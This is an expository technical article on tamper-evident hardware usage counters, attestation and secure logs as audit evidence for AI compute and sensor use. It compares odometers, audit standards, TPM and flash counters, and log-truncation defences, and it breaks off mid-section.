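# Tamper-evident hardware usage counters as audit evidence for AI compute and sensor use

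## What a usage counter is and what an auditor asks of it

A hardware usage counter is a number stored in a device that rises each time the device does something and that the device's operator cannot set back. A car's odometer is a familiar example. It rises with every mile and keeps its value when the engine is off, so a buyer can see how far the car has been driven. Researchers in AI governance have proposed similar counters for AI chips, so that an outsider could check how much computing a company has done. Cameras and microphones could also have counters that would rise each time the sensor came on.

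Odometers are a useful model partly because people tamper with them. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines odometer fraud as disconnecting, resetting or altering the instrument to change the mileage it shows, and estimated in 2002 that Americans sell more than 450,000 vehicles a year with false readings. Insurance Journal (2025) reports an estimate by Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, that 2.45 million cars on the road have had their odometers rolled back, 14 percent more than a year earlier. Carfax blames the change from mechanical to digital odometers and the cheap tools that can alter them.

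Buyers can check for odometer rollback by comparing the reading with other evidence. For newer cars, US law requires the seller to write the mileage on the title when ownership changes, so a later, lower reading reveals a rollback. NHTSA also advises buyers to check maintenance records and oil-change stickers, and to look at the tyres, because a car showing 20,000 miles or less should still have its first set. According to Carfax, mileage is now recorded more often, which makes discrepancies easier to find.

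### Readings, operators and auditors

A usage counter is a number held in hardware that rises with each counted event, such as a mile travelled, a calculation, a power-on or a camera activation. A reading is the counter's value at a stated moment, as reported to the auditor. The operator runs the device, and the auditor reads the counter and checks it against the operator's records. Declared use is the use those records account for.

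In the example of a leased van with a yearly mileage cap, the firm driving the van is the operator and the leasing company is the auditor. The odometer reads 30,000 in January and 43,000 in December, a rise of 13,000 miles. The firm's trip log accounts for 11,200 of those miles and the garage's test drives for another 50. The unexplained count is the part of the rise between two readings that declared use, testing and maintenance do not account for, which here is 1,750 miles.

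The subtraction is worth doing only if the counter is non-resettable, meaning that the operator cannot lower it or set it to zero, even by cutting the power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this type of component, which engineers call a monotonic counter. Its value can only increase, and the counter keeps that value while the chip is off.

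As the van also shows, the party holding the device has a reason to want a low number. Most work on chip security, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, has instead aimed to protect the user's secrets from outsiders. When a chip has to report its user's activity, the user becomes a possible attacker who has the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it. An adversarial audit is one that takes this possibility into account.

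### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responsive

Engineers use several similar terms for different kinds of protection against interference. A tamper-resistant device costs more to attack than some, but not all, attackers can pay. A tamper-responsive device (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") reacts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its cryptographic keys if someone opens the enclosure. A tamper-evident device may not stop anyone, but it lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened. The reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence* ties the term to an irreversible physical change that an auditor can later observe. The same entry describes "tamper-proof" as a word that marketing departments like and engineers treat as an aspiration.

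An odometer with a steel housing is tamper-resistant, one that wipes its memory when someone opens it is tamper-responsive, and one with a numbered seal across the housing is tamper-evident. One odometer can be all three. The seal matters to an auditor because someone might get through the housing without leaving a mark, and the auditor would then believe a false number. An auditor who finds a broken seal knows to distrust the number.

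The seal works only if somebody inspects it, and it deters only people who mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt an earlier classification of settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they want to avoid discovery. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend a good deal but still want to stay hidden. In openly adversarial settings, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Against an open attacker, tamper evidence shows that the count can no longer be trusted but does not recover the correct count.

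Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nonetheless argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for agreements between states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect diversion of nuclear material but have no power to prevent it. Ansari reasons that a state with a good semiconductor laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be economically implausible and the attempt would leave traces. The argument is persuasive for a state that loses something by being caught, but weaker against the threat Ansari considers more serious, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing. Inspectors would find no broken seal on a chip that was compromised before it left the factory.

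### What auditors accept as evidence

Financial auditors have long worked under similar conditions. They must decide whether to believe a claim made by a party that keeps most of the relevant records and gains if the claim is accepted. Their professional standards therefore explain in detail what makes evidence good. The standards concern financial statements, so applying them to a counter is an analogy, but a close one.

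The international standard is ISA 500, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues and national regulators adopt. Ireland's version is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). The counterpart for public companies in the United States is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would change ISA 500's definition of audit evidence and strengthen its requirements on relevance and reliability. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The existing standard remains in force, since IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. Newer amendments to AS 1105 apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB (2025).

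Both standards require an auditor to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and the amount needed grows with the risk that the claim is false. Appropriateness is its quality, which the standards divide into relevance and reliability. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, although IAASA's text uses "may not" where PCAOB's uses "cannot". For example, if the operator can reset a counter, a thousand readings from it are about as useful to an auditor as one.

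Relevance is the logical connection between the evidence and the claim, and it depends on the direction in which the auditor is testing. In IAASA's example, an auditor who suspects that a company has understated its accounts payable cannot find the missing debts by checking the recorded ones. The relevant evidence is in later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Undeclared use of a device is also an understatement, so checking the jobs in an operator's log cannot reveal the jobs left out of it. The auditor has to start from a record the operator did not write and check the log against it, and a usage counter could serve as that record.

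Another advantage of a counter over a visit is that its cumulative count covers the whole interval between visits. Both standards state that observation provides evidence only about the moment when it takes place, and that people may behave differently while someone watches.

Audit evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. A usage counter is hard to place under this rule because it sits inside the operator's machine. If the operator can change the reading, it is one more company record, and the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness. Otherwise, it is closer to a statement from an independent party. The PCAOB's recent amendments in the United States deal with a comparable case, electronic information that a company receives from outside and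 passes on to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must then test either whether the company modified it or whether the company's controls over it work. A reading that the operator forwards calls for the same treatment.

### Three questions for any counter

An auditor applying these tests to a usage counter asks whether the number could have been lowered, whether every relevant event raises it, and what the event implies about the claim under audit.

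An operator might lower a reading by winding the counter back, swapping it for one with a smaller total, restoring an old copy of the memory that holds it, or cutting the power while the device is saving a new value. The operator might also leave the counter alone and misreport its value, which is why the definition of a reading includes the words "as reported to the auditor". The usual remedy for misreporting is attestation, in which the device signs a statement with a key it holds so that the auditor can check which device made it.

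An auditor also needs to know whether every relevant event raised the number. PCAOB calls this completeness (all the transactions that should be in the accounts are there) and distinguishes it from occurrence (the recorded transactions took place). If a driver disconnects the odometer for a weekend, each reading is still higher than the last, so the series looks normal. It also looks normal if the driver uses a second van that the leasing company doesn't know about. O'Gara and colleagues warn of the same selective reporting with AI chips, where an operator can leave out some devices unless the auditor knows which ones took part in a piece of work. A signature doesn't help, because a secure component that receives corrupted input will process it correctly and produce untrustworthy output. Evidence of a gap has to come from outside the counter, as when worn tyres contradict a low mileage.

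The last question is whether the count is relevant to the claim. Miles driven can show how worn the van is, but they are poor evidence of where it went. A count of power-ons that can't be lowered and misses nothing could still be useless for a claim about the amount of computing, because a chip that started once in January and ran at full load until December would show a single event. A camera's activation count shows that the camera came on, but not what it recorded. PCAOB also makes relevance depend partly on detail and timing. A yearly total, for example, has little bearing on a claim about one night in March.

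Even a counter that does well on all of these can reveal a discrepancy but not explain it. When two sources conflict, both standards require the auditor to do further work to resolve the matter, and a missing page in the trip log may account for 1,750 unexplained miles. IAASA's text also treats the absence of information as evidence, such as when management refuses to provide a statement the auditor has requested. An operator's refusal to produce a reading is much the same.

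### Why anyone wants a count for AI

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip that engineers first designed for drawing images. The usual unit of their work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form that allows fractions. (Here "operation" always means a FLOP.)

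Accelerators do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and each answer also requires operations. Training a leading model takes many accelerators working together, more than 100,000 in an example from O'Gara and colleagues, so the operation count for a training run is the total across all of them.

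Governments became interested in this number because it is one of the few things about AI development that an outsider might measure. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, and large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and some proposals for international agreements would cap the number of operations.

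However, all of the rules that Ansari reviewed in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on computing totals reported by the companies themselves, with no independent technical way to check that a total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. (The president revoked the American reporting order in January 2025.) Auditors call such totals information produced by the company, and they most need to test whether the totals are complete. The proposed agreements would require stronger verification because rival states would have to rely on each other's totals, and Ansari concludes that the agreements depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the necessary standard.

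As far as public documents show, no AI chip ships with a usage counter built for adversarial audit. Current accelerators count operations to help engineers tune software, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset those counters. Ansari labels the on-chip meter that an auditor would want "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Many of the parts, such as monotonic counters and protected memory, are older, better tested and already used in ordinary computing. Their designers had other attackers in mind, however, and O'Gara and colleagues want rigorous tests of how well such parts resist an attacker who owns the machine.

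## How hardware stores a number that can only go up

A usage counter for an AI chip needs memory that is very fast and keeps its contents without power, but no common type of memory has both properties. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, can keep up with a number that changes billions of times a second, but it loses its contents when the power fails. Flash and EEPROM, which are used in USB sticks and small controllers, keep their contents for years without power, but each write takes milliseconds and wears the memory slightly. O'Gara and colleagues outline several possible solutions for AI chips.

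The counter must also be wide enough never to fill, or else stop at its maximum. If it started again from zero when full, the operator could reset it just by keeping the chip busy. A counter with *n* binary digits, or bits, can hold values up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If every operation were counted at that rate, a 32-bit counter would fill in about four millionths of a second, a 64-bit counter in about 5.1 hours, and a 96-bit counter in about 2.5 million years. A 64-bit counter would last about 580 million years if it rose only once per 10<sup>12</sup> operations, and the uncounted remainder would never exceed a thousandth of a second's work.

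### Burning a fuse for each count

A fuse on a chip is a tiny link that a current can permanently break, or "burn". A chip can count events by burning one fuse for each, so that the count is the number of burned fuses. O'Gara and colleagues call this unary counting. A power cut doesn't change fuses that have already burned. At worst, it interrupts a burn in progress, and if the chip burns each fuse before allowing the event, any resulting error makes the count too high.

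The drawback is that ten fuses can count only to ten, while ten bits of flash can count to 1,023. Burning a fuse also takes microseconds or longer, and our accelerator performs a billion operations in one microsecond. O'Gara and colleagues think the technique is practical only for rare events with low totals, such as activating licences that a chip might need to keep running. It could also count power-ons, since a device that starts once a day would use about 3,650 fuses in ten years.

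### Rewriting flash at each count

Flash and EEPROM counters are limited by speed and wear. The highest count is not a problem because they store an ordinary binary number, and twelve bytes are enough for 96 bits. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) gives about 20 milliseconds for a write to one type of protected flash counter. The accelerator would perform 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations in that time.

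Memory wears out with repeated writes. Makers commonly rate EEPROM for about 100,000 writes per location, and some flash for only 10,000. At 100,000 writes, a location lasts about 11 years if the chip saves the count every hour, but only 28 hours if it saves every second. Designers can make the memory last longer by writing to many locations in turn, a technique called wear levelling. With that rating, saving every second for five years would take about 1,600 locations, which is a small amount of memory.

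A power cut during a write can leave neither the old value nor the new one, because flash has to erase a location before rewriting it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator might cut the power at that moment on purpose. The usual protection is to keep two copies and overwrite only the older one. After a restart, the chip takes the higher of the valid copies, so the cut loses at most the count in progress. This is good enough for infrequent events. A camera that turns on 100 times a day would take almost three years to wear out a single location.

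### Fast memory with a last-moment save

For faster events, O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the value in SRAM and adding a capacitor, which stores enough charge to power the circuit while it copies the value to flash after the supply fails. The counter then runs at the speed of SRAM and can have as many bits as the designer likes. It writes to flash only at each power-down, so flash rated for 100,000 writes would allow ten power-downs a day for 27 years.

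The count survives a power cut as long as the last save works. If the capacitor has aged or someone has disabled it, the chip loses everything it has counted since the previous power-down. Machines in data centres can run for months without powering down, and our accelerator performs about 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which the chip also saves to flash at regular intervals, such as once an hour, so the capacitor has to preserve only what was counted since the last of these saves.

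### Saving at intervals and rounding up

Without a working capacitor, a chip that saves its count every hour can lose up to 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations from that count, a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU's extra duties begin. But if 100,000 chips each lose an hour's count at the same time, the loss is 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 3.6 percent of the EU figure, and an operator could cause such losses repeatedly.

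Rounding up removes the incentive to cut the power. Each time the chip starts, it adds the maximum number of operations it could have performed since the last save, here 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the reading is never below the true count. The chip has to save the rounded value before it does any new work. Otherwise a second power cut would return it to the same starting point, and the work in between would not be counted.

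Rounding up can overcount. The amount added is about right if the chip ran at full capacity until just before a save was due, but almost none of it is real work if the chip was idle or lost power just after a save. A chip that restarts once a day could overcount by up to an hour's work a day, or about 4 percent of its full capacity. O'Gara and colleagues also object to omitting the capacitor because saving to flash takes too long and frequent saves could wear it out, so such a design could not keep an exact count of operations. A chip with a capacitor could use rounding as a fallback if the last save fails.

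An auditor can tolerate an overcount much better than an undercount. An undercount hides the undeclared use that the auditor is looking for, perhaps permanently. An overcount adds to the unexplained count, which gives the operator a reason to produce its records of power failures. However, a dishonest operator could blame undeclared use on power cuts. A second, small counter that rises by one at each start would limit this excuse. If the chip started ten times between two readings, for example, rounding can explain at most 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

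Every start now requires a write, so frequent restarts can wear the memory out. Designers have to decide what the chip does when that happens. Stopping the chip protects the count, but a worn memory cell can then put an expensive accelerator out of service.

### The counter in a TPM

Many PCs already round up this way using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and other small secrets, either on its own chip or in firmware inside the processor. *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, lets software create 64-bit counters that only an increment command can change.

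In the basic version, the TPM writes the new value to non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) at every increment. A faster version keeps the value in working memory and saves it only when a certain number of its lowest bits roll over to zero. With 12 such bits, the TPM saves once every 4,096 increments, so a memory that lasts for 300,000 writes could record more than 1.2 billion increments.

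If the power fails without an orderly shutdown, the TPM sets those low bits to ones at the next start. This gives the highest value the counter could have reached without triggering another save. In TCG's example, converted from hexadecimal, the saved value is 95,137 and the counter restarts at 98,303. The true count lay between the two, so the overcount is at most 3,166. The next increment brings the counter to 98,304, a multiple of 4,096, and the TPM saves it immediately. TCG chose the starting value so that it does not rise again if the power fails a second time before anyone uses the counter. In *NV Indexes*, Arthur, Challener and Goldman say the counter may skip some counts but never rolls back or misses an increment.

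An attacker also cannot reset a counter by deleting it and creating a new one with the same name. The TPM keeps the highest value any deleted counter had reached, and a new counter starts above it.

An auditor still could not be sure the count is complete, because the number goes up only when software sends the command. If the operator's software skips the command, the TPM stores a count that is too low. Each command also adds only one, so software cannot record an hour's worth of operations in a single step.

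### Counters in flash storage and secure elements

Phones and tablets often contain flash storage with a small protected area called a replay-protected memory block, or RPMB, which guards against someone resending an old, genuine message. *i.MX RT eMMC RPMB Enablement* (2023), a guide for engineers from the chipmaker NXP, explains how it works. The device maker programs a secret key into the memory, which can be done only once, and the processor holds the same key. For each write, the processor sends the data, the address, the current value of a write counter, and a code computed from all three using the key. The memory computes the code itself and checks that the two match. The counter rises after each successful write, so the memory rejects a resent message because its counter value is out of date.

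The counter is four bytes long. Prado notes in *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC* that the specification forbids resetting it and that it stays at its maximum, about 4.3 billion, instead of overflowing. It counts writes to the protected area, not uses of the device. A manufacturer could make it track use by requiring one protected write before each camera activation, for example.

A secure element is a small separate chip that protects cryptographic keys. Microchip's *Counter Command* describes one with a counter that stops at 10,000. Whoever sets up the chip permanently sets the counter's starting value, so an auditor would need to know it. Microchip designed the counter never to lose counts, even if the power fails during counting, but warns that it may then jump by more than one. The *Counter Command* page for another secure element, the ECC608, gives a maximum of 2,097,151 and the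 same warning.

Unlike the TPM's 64-bit counters, the smaller counter can be attached to a secret key, so that the chip itself raises the count each time it computes an authentication code with the key. The key stops working when the count reaches 10,000. Software cannot use the key in this way without raising the count, so the count is complete for that one kind of event.

### A chain of hashes

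A cryptographic hash function can also give a counter some protection, even in memory that anyone can rewrite. The function turns any input into a short string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the input. European patent EP 3384629, *System and Method for Tamper-Resistant Device Usage Metering* (2022), describes a counter on an RFID or NFC radio tag that relies on such a function.

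Suppose the tag should count to 1,000. The maker picks a random value, applies the hash function to it 1,000 times and signs the result, called the head of the chain. The tag starts with a count of 0, the random value and the signed head. At each use, the device adds one to the count and replaces the stored value with its hash. After three uses, an auditor can confirm the count by applying the function to the stored value 997 more times and checking that the result matches the head. To change the count to 2, a forger would also need the previous value in the chain, which the current value does not reveal. Later values are easy to compute, so a forger who has only the tag's current contents can raise the count but not lower it.

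The chain's length sets the maximum count, and a longer chain takes more work to check. The patent also covers versions with several sub-counters. The hash function does not protect against someone who copied the whole tag earlier and later restores that copy. If the auditor read 500 in January and the true count is now 800, a copy from the day the count was 510 would pass every mathematical check. Only memory that resists being restored to its earlier contents can rule this out.

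### Rollback

Rollback means returning a counter or log to an earlier state. None of the counters on sale could hold an operation count directly, so an AI chip would more likely keep its large total as a signed record in ordinary storage and use a small hardware counter to protect the record from rollback. Without the counter, an operator who could neither read nor alter the record could still replace it with last month's copy, which would have a valid signature. Hartono and colleagues describe a similar case in cloud computing, in which a provider's staff look at sensitive data and then roll back the audit system to hide that they did so.

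The CRISP system uses the standard defense against someone restoring old data. The software raises the hardware counter whenever it saves, and stores the counter's value with the data. If record 700 is the latest and someone restores record 690, the hardware still shows 700. CRISP detects the mismatch at the next start and halts. Even modest counters would be enough for hourly records. Microchip's smaller one would last 417 days and its larger one 239 years.

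*Chimera* (2026), a design for groups of servers that must agree on shared data, shows that either order of saving a record and raising the counter has a drawback. If the machine raises the counter first, a crash before it saves leaves the counter ahead of the newest record. This looks exactly like a rollback, and the machine cannot recover. If it saves first, a crash does no harm, but an attacker can save several different records under one counter value and later restore an old one. An auditor should prefer raising the counter first, even though it means more downtime for the operator. The reason is the same as with rounding up. A false alarm leads to an investigation, whereas an operator's choice among several valid totals may never be discovered.

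Because hardware counters are slow, designers often let one increment cover many changes. CRISP offers this as an option, but an attacker can then undo any changes in the unfinished batch. *CVM-Store* (2026) does something similar for confidential virtual machines, which are rented cloud computers whose memory the provider cannot read. It groups changes into periods called epochs. A crash can lose at most one epoch of changes if the machine waits for each epoch to be secured before continuing, and at most two if it doesn't wait.

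### Intel's counter service and ROTE

Intel once offered a ready-made monotonic counter with its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which create protected regions of memory, called enclaves, that even the operating system cannot read. Programs in an enclave could request a counter from an accompanying service. On Windows, a separate Intel controller kept the value in non-volatile memory, and *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds per increment. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) cites independent measurements of between 4 and 17 increments a second. In Hartono and colleagues' comparison, the counters lasted about 1.05 million uses.

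Availability was a more basic problem. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, the company withdrew the service from all Linux platforms with version 2.9 of its development kit but kept it for Windows 10. Intel also says that its server hardware lacks the Platform Services Enclave, which such features depend on. Data centres run mostly on Linux servers, so the counter was missing where an auditor of AI computing would want it. Some cloud providers turned to TPMs instead. *CVM-Store* notes that confidential virtual machines also have no monotonic counter of their own and must rely on an outside trusted party.

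ROTE, a system presented in 2017, does not use a hardware counter. Instead, a group of machines keep one another's counters in working memory, and a machine that restarts can get its latest value from the others. This is faster and does not wear out flash memory. The table compares Hartono and colleagues' figures, and its last column multiplies the limit by the time per increment.

| Counter | Limit | Time per increment | Runs out in constant use after |
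|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX service | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 1 to 3 days |
| TPM, writing each count | 300,000 to 1.4 million | about 25 ms | 2 to 10 hours |
| RPMB | 4.3 billion | about 20 ms | 2.7 years |
| ROTE with four servers | none | 1–3 ms | never |

*Trust Management as a Service* nevertheless describes ROTE's protection as less robust than that of hardware counters. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the group keeps its record of the count only while enough of its machines stay running. A company protecting itself against one bad server can accept that. In an adversarial audit, the operator might own every server in the group and be able to restart them all, so some of the machines would have to belong to the auditor or a third party.

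Hardware counters can be vulnerable when the attacker holds the device. In *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay*, Hatleback (2020) warned on behalf of the CERT Coordination Center, which publicises security flaws, that someone with physical access could mislead a device about what its protected memory contained. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) examined a related type of flash-chip counter in PCs on the market and found that physical access was enough to forge or bypass some of these counters. None of the affected chipmakers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws.

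## How a reading is signed and tied to a log

A reading passes through the operator's software and network before it reaches the auditor, so it needs attestation. The chip signs the reading with a private key that never leaves the chip, so nothing else can produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

### One reading, from chip to auditor

Suppose an auditor wants the December reading of accelerator 0417. The auditor sends a long random number, called a nonce, to the operator, whose software passes it to the chip. The chip signs a short message containing the nonce, its identity, its firmware version and the counter value, 61,204, and the operator's software sends the signed message back. The auditor looks up the chip's public key in a registry, uses it to check the signature, and confirms that the nonce matches the one sent.

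The signature covers all four items together, so the operator cannot change the counter value from 61,204 to 48,000, or paste in the value from another reply, without invalidating the signature.

The nonce stops the operator from answering December's request with November's reply, which has a genuine signature but a lower count. The nonce has to be unpredictable. If the auditor numbered the requests instead, the operator could have the chip sign a reply to December's request in November and save it. The nonce also limits when the reading could have been signed, without relying on the chip's clock, because the chip must have signed it after the auditor sent the request and before the reply arrived.

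The chip's identity in the signed reading prevents the operator from substituting a reading from an idle accelerator in another rack. The firmware version lets the auditor detect a genuine chip running altered or outdated firmware that skips some events. The version is reliable only if a fixed part of the chip identifies the firmware before it runs. Otherwise, altered firmware could report whatever version the auditor expects.

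In *TrInc*, Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) built a device that does most of this. It contains little more than a counter and a key, and it can connect to a computer over USB. Its signed replies include the nonce, the device's identity, the counter's identity and the counter value, but no firmware version. The counter is identified because the device can hold several, and a dishonest owner might otherwise report a lower one. A reply with a public-key signature took 198 milliseconds on a smartcard, while the researchers' PC needed 8.6 milliseconds for such a signature. The researchers attribute the slowness to the fact that trusted hardware is usually used for just a few operations while a computer starts. The delay hardly matters for a reading taken once an hour.

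### The registry of device keys

An operator could create a key pair on a laptop and sign any number with it, so the auditor needs to know which public keys belong to real devices. In TrInc, the manufacturer gives each device its own key pair and a certificate for the public key. The device's identity is a hash of that public key.

Levin and colleagues leave the form of the certificate open but suggest that it could lead back to a well-known authority that oversees production. The auditor then has to trust both the authority and the manufacturer. If the manufacturer kept copies of the private keys and the operator obtained one, the operator could sign readings without the chip. If two devices had the same identity, the operator could run one and report readings from the other.

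A certificate shows that a device is genuine, but not how many devices the operator has. A registry that also records who holds each device lets the auditor notice when a device has not reported. Someone has to update the registry as devices break or change hands, and revoke any key that an attacker with physical access has extracted from a device.

### A log with one entry missing

A signed reading gives the auditor a total, which the operator has to explain with a log. Suppose an accelerator's counter rises by one at the start of each job, and the chip writes a log entry each time. Each entry contains the new counter value and a hash of the previous entry. The table shows five entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters. The auditor computes the last column from the entries, so it is not part of the log.

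| Counter value | Start of job | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Monday 09:00 | 3c91 | 7be2 |
| 102 | Monday 14:00 | 7be2 | 15d0 |
| 103 | Tuesday 02:00 | 15d0 | a94f |
| 104 | Tuesday 10:00 | a94f | 60c8 |
| 105 | Wednesday 09:00 | 60c8 | e217 |

The operator deletes entry 103, which recorded an undeclared job at two in the morning. The auditor now sees entry 102 followed by entry 104. The hashes don't match either, since entry 104 contains a94f but entry 102 hashes to 15d0.

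A more careful operator would renumber the last two entries as 103 and 104 and replace a94f with 15d0. This changes the hash of the altered entry, so the operator must also correct the entry after it. But anyone can compute a hash, and a short program could repair a log of any length. The result would be a consistent log of four entries, 101 to 104.

The chip can prevent this by signing each entry's hash together with its counter value, and by never signing two entries under the same value. The operator then cannot get a signature for the new entry 103, because the counter has already passed 103. TrInc works this way. Its designers were mainly concerned with people who make conflicting statements to different parties, such as an operator who keeps one log for a regulator and another for a foreign inspector. With one signed entry per counter value, the second log would have no valid signatures.

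A count of operations would rise by far more than one between entries. TrInc allows for such jumps because each signed statement contains the counter's value before and after the increase. If one entry takes the counter from 4,000 to 9,500, the next must start at 9,500. If it starts at 12,000 instead, an auditor knows that 2,500 counts have no entry.

### Entries cut from the end

Suppose the operator keeps entry 103 but deletes 104 and 105. The remaining numbers are consecutive, the hashes match and the signatures are genuine, so the log looks the same as that of a chip that has been idle since Tuesday morning. A hash chain cannot reveal this deletion because each entry refers only to the one before it, and no later entry remains to refer to the missing ones.

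A fresh reading reveals whether entries have been cut from the end of the log. Suppose the auditor sends a nonce and the chip signs it together with the counter value, 105. If the log stops at 103, two entries are missing. Levin and colleagues describe an audit procedure based on this check. The auditor sends a nonce and the number of the last entry examined at the previous audit. The reply must contain a signed current value and every entry after that one, up to the current value. If the previous audit ended at 101, the operator must supply four entries, 102 through 105.

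The auditor learns how many entries are missing but not what was in them. An operator might blame the gap on a crash that happened after the counter increased but before the computer saved the signed entry. TrInc weakens this excuse by keeping the most recent signed statements, perhaps ten, inside the device, where the operator can retrieve them after a power failure. The statements contain only hashes of the entries, so the operator still has to save the entries themselves separately.

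Signing every entry is slow. With a public-key signature, TrInc's smartcard took 230 milliseconds to raise the counter and sign, so it could handle about four entries a second. This is fast enough to log jobs or power-ons, but a busier log needs a faster method.

### Keys that change with every entry

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a log on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The method takes little computation and doesn't require a hardware counter or a public-key signature for each entry. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a conference version of the paper, sets out the steps.

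The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the key to compute an authentication code for the newest hash. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after entry 105 finds only the key for entry 106. Because a hash cannot be reversed, the attacker cannot recover the key for entry 103 and rewrite that entry. The trusted machine still has the first key and can compute every later key from it. It can also check the whole log with a single code, because the newest hash depends on every earlier entry.

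The method detects deletion but cannot prevent it, which according to Schneier and Kelsey would take storage that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. It only partly protects against the removal of entries from the end of a log. When the machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry, and an attacker cannot forge one at an earlier point because the key for that point is gone. While the log is still open, however, a shortened copy may pass for the log of a machine that has had nothing more to record. In *EmLog*, Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2017) rate the scheme as failing against attacks that cut off the end.

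*Continuous Tamper-Proof Logging Using TPM 2.0* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2014) adds a nonce to detect a log that has been cut short. The auditor sends this random number, and the machine must return an authentication code for it made with its current key. If an attacker has cut the log back to entry 103, the correct code would require the key for entry 104, which the machine has already erased. The position in the chain of keys thus acts as a software counter.

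The design uses the TPM's hardware counter to protect the key from rollback, which would be possible if the key were simply saved to disk at shutdown. Before a shutdown, the TPM encrypts the key and will decrypt it only while the counter has a particular value. At the next start, the logging program recovers the key and raises the counter, so the TPM will no longer decrypt any older copy. Logging is fast because most entries don't involve the TPM. On a PC with a simulated TPM, the program recorded 100,000 entries in 5.1 seconds. Checking 10.2 million entries took 234 seconds.

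That speed depended on writing entries to disk in blocks of 512. With blocks of 16, the same 100,000 entries took 53 seconds. With larger blocks, a power cut can erase more unsaved entries. The TPM counts power failures, so the auditor can see that one has happened, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish an accident from sabotage. A usage log can avoid most of this risk because it records entries much less often. At one entry a minute, a block of 512 would take eight and a half hours to fill, but writing each entry to disk immediately would add almost no overhead.

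Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022), in *HARDLOG*, report that existing audit systems protect log entries in batches, sometimes tens of seconds after the events, and that attackers can change the entries in the meantime. They propose a separate audit device to protect entries sooner.

### When the operator is the attacker from the start

Changing the keys over time protects entries made before an attacker takes control of the machine. Schneier and Kelsey are clear that nothing can protect later entries, since the attacker can then make the machine write anything. It is reasonable to assume that a burglar or hacker takes control only after logging has begun, but in an adversarial audit the operator has controlled the machine since it arrived. An operator who controls the logging software can save a copy of every key instead of erasing it, and later rewrite the log from any point.

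The keys and the logging program therefore have to be in a part of the hardware that the operator doesn't control. EmLog partly does this for phones and small connected devices by running in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the main processor similar to Intel's enclaves. On a development board with an ARM processor, EmLog handled 430 to 625 entries a second and needed about five times as much storage as an unprotected log.

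EmLog also signs each block of entries with a private key. A signature takes about 20 milliseconds, but one can cover a hundred entries. In the two schemes with changing keys, whoever checks the log must know the secret that generates all the keys, and could use it to forge entries. An operator accused of undeclared use could then accuse the auditor of inventing the evidence. A public-key signature settles that dispute because the auditor can check it without being able to forge it, which would matter a good deal between rival states.

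EmLog can keep its encrypted log blocks in the device's ordinary file system, where an attacker can delete them. Shepherd and colleagues also urge caution about military and governmental use and exclude hardware attacks from their threat model. An operator with physical access to an accelerator could attempt such attacks.

### An outside notary

The newest part of the record can also be kept outside the operator's building. Schneier and Kelsey note that their method would be unnecessary if a machine always had a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer, because it could send every entry there immediately. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) presents a lighter version for large numbers of smart devices with unreliable connections.

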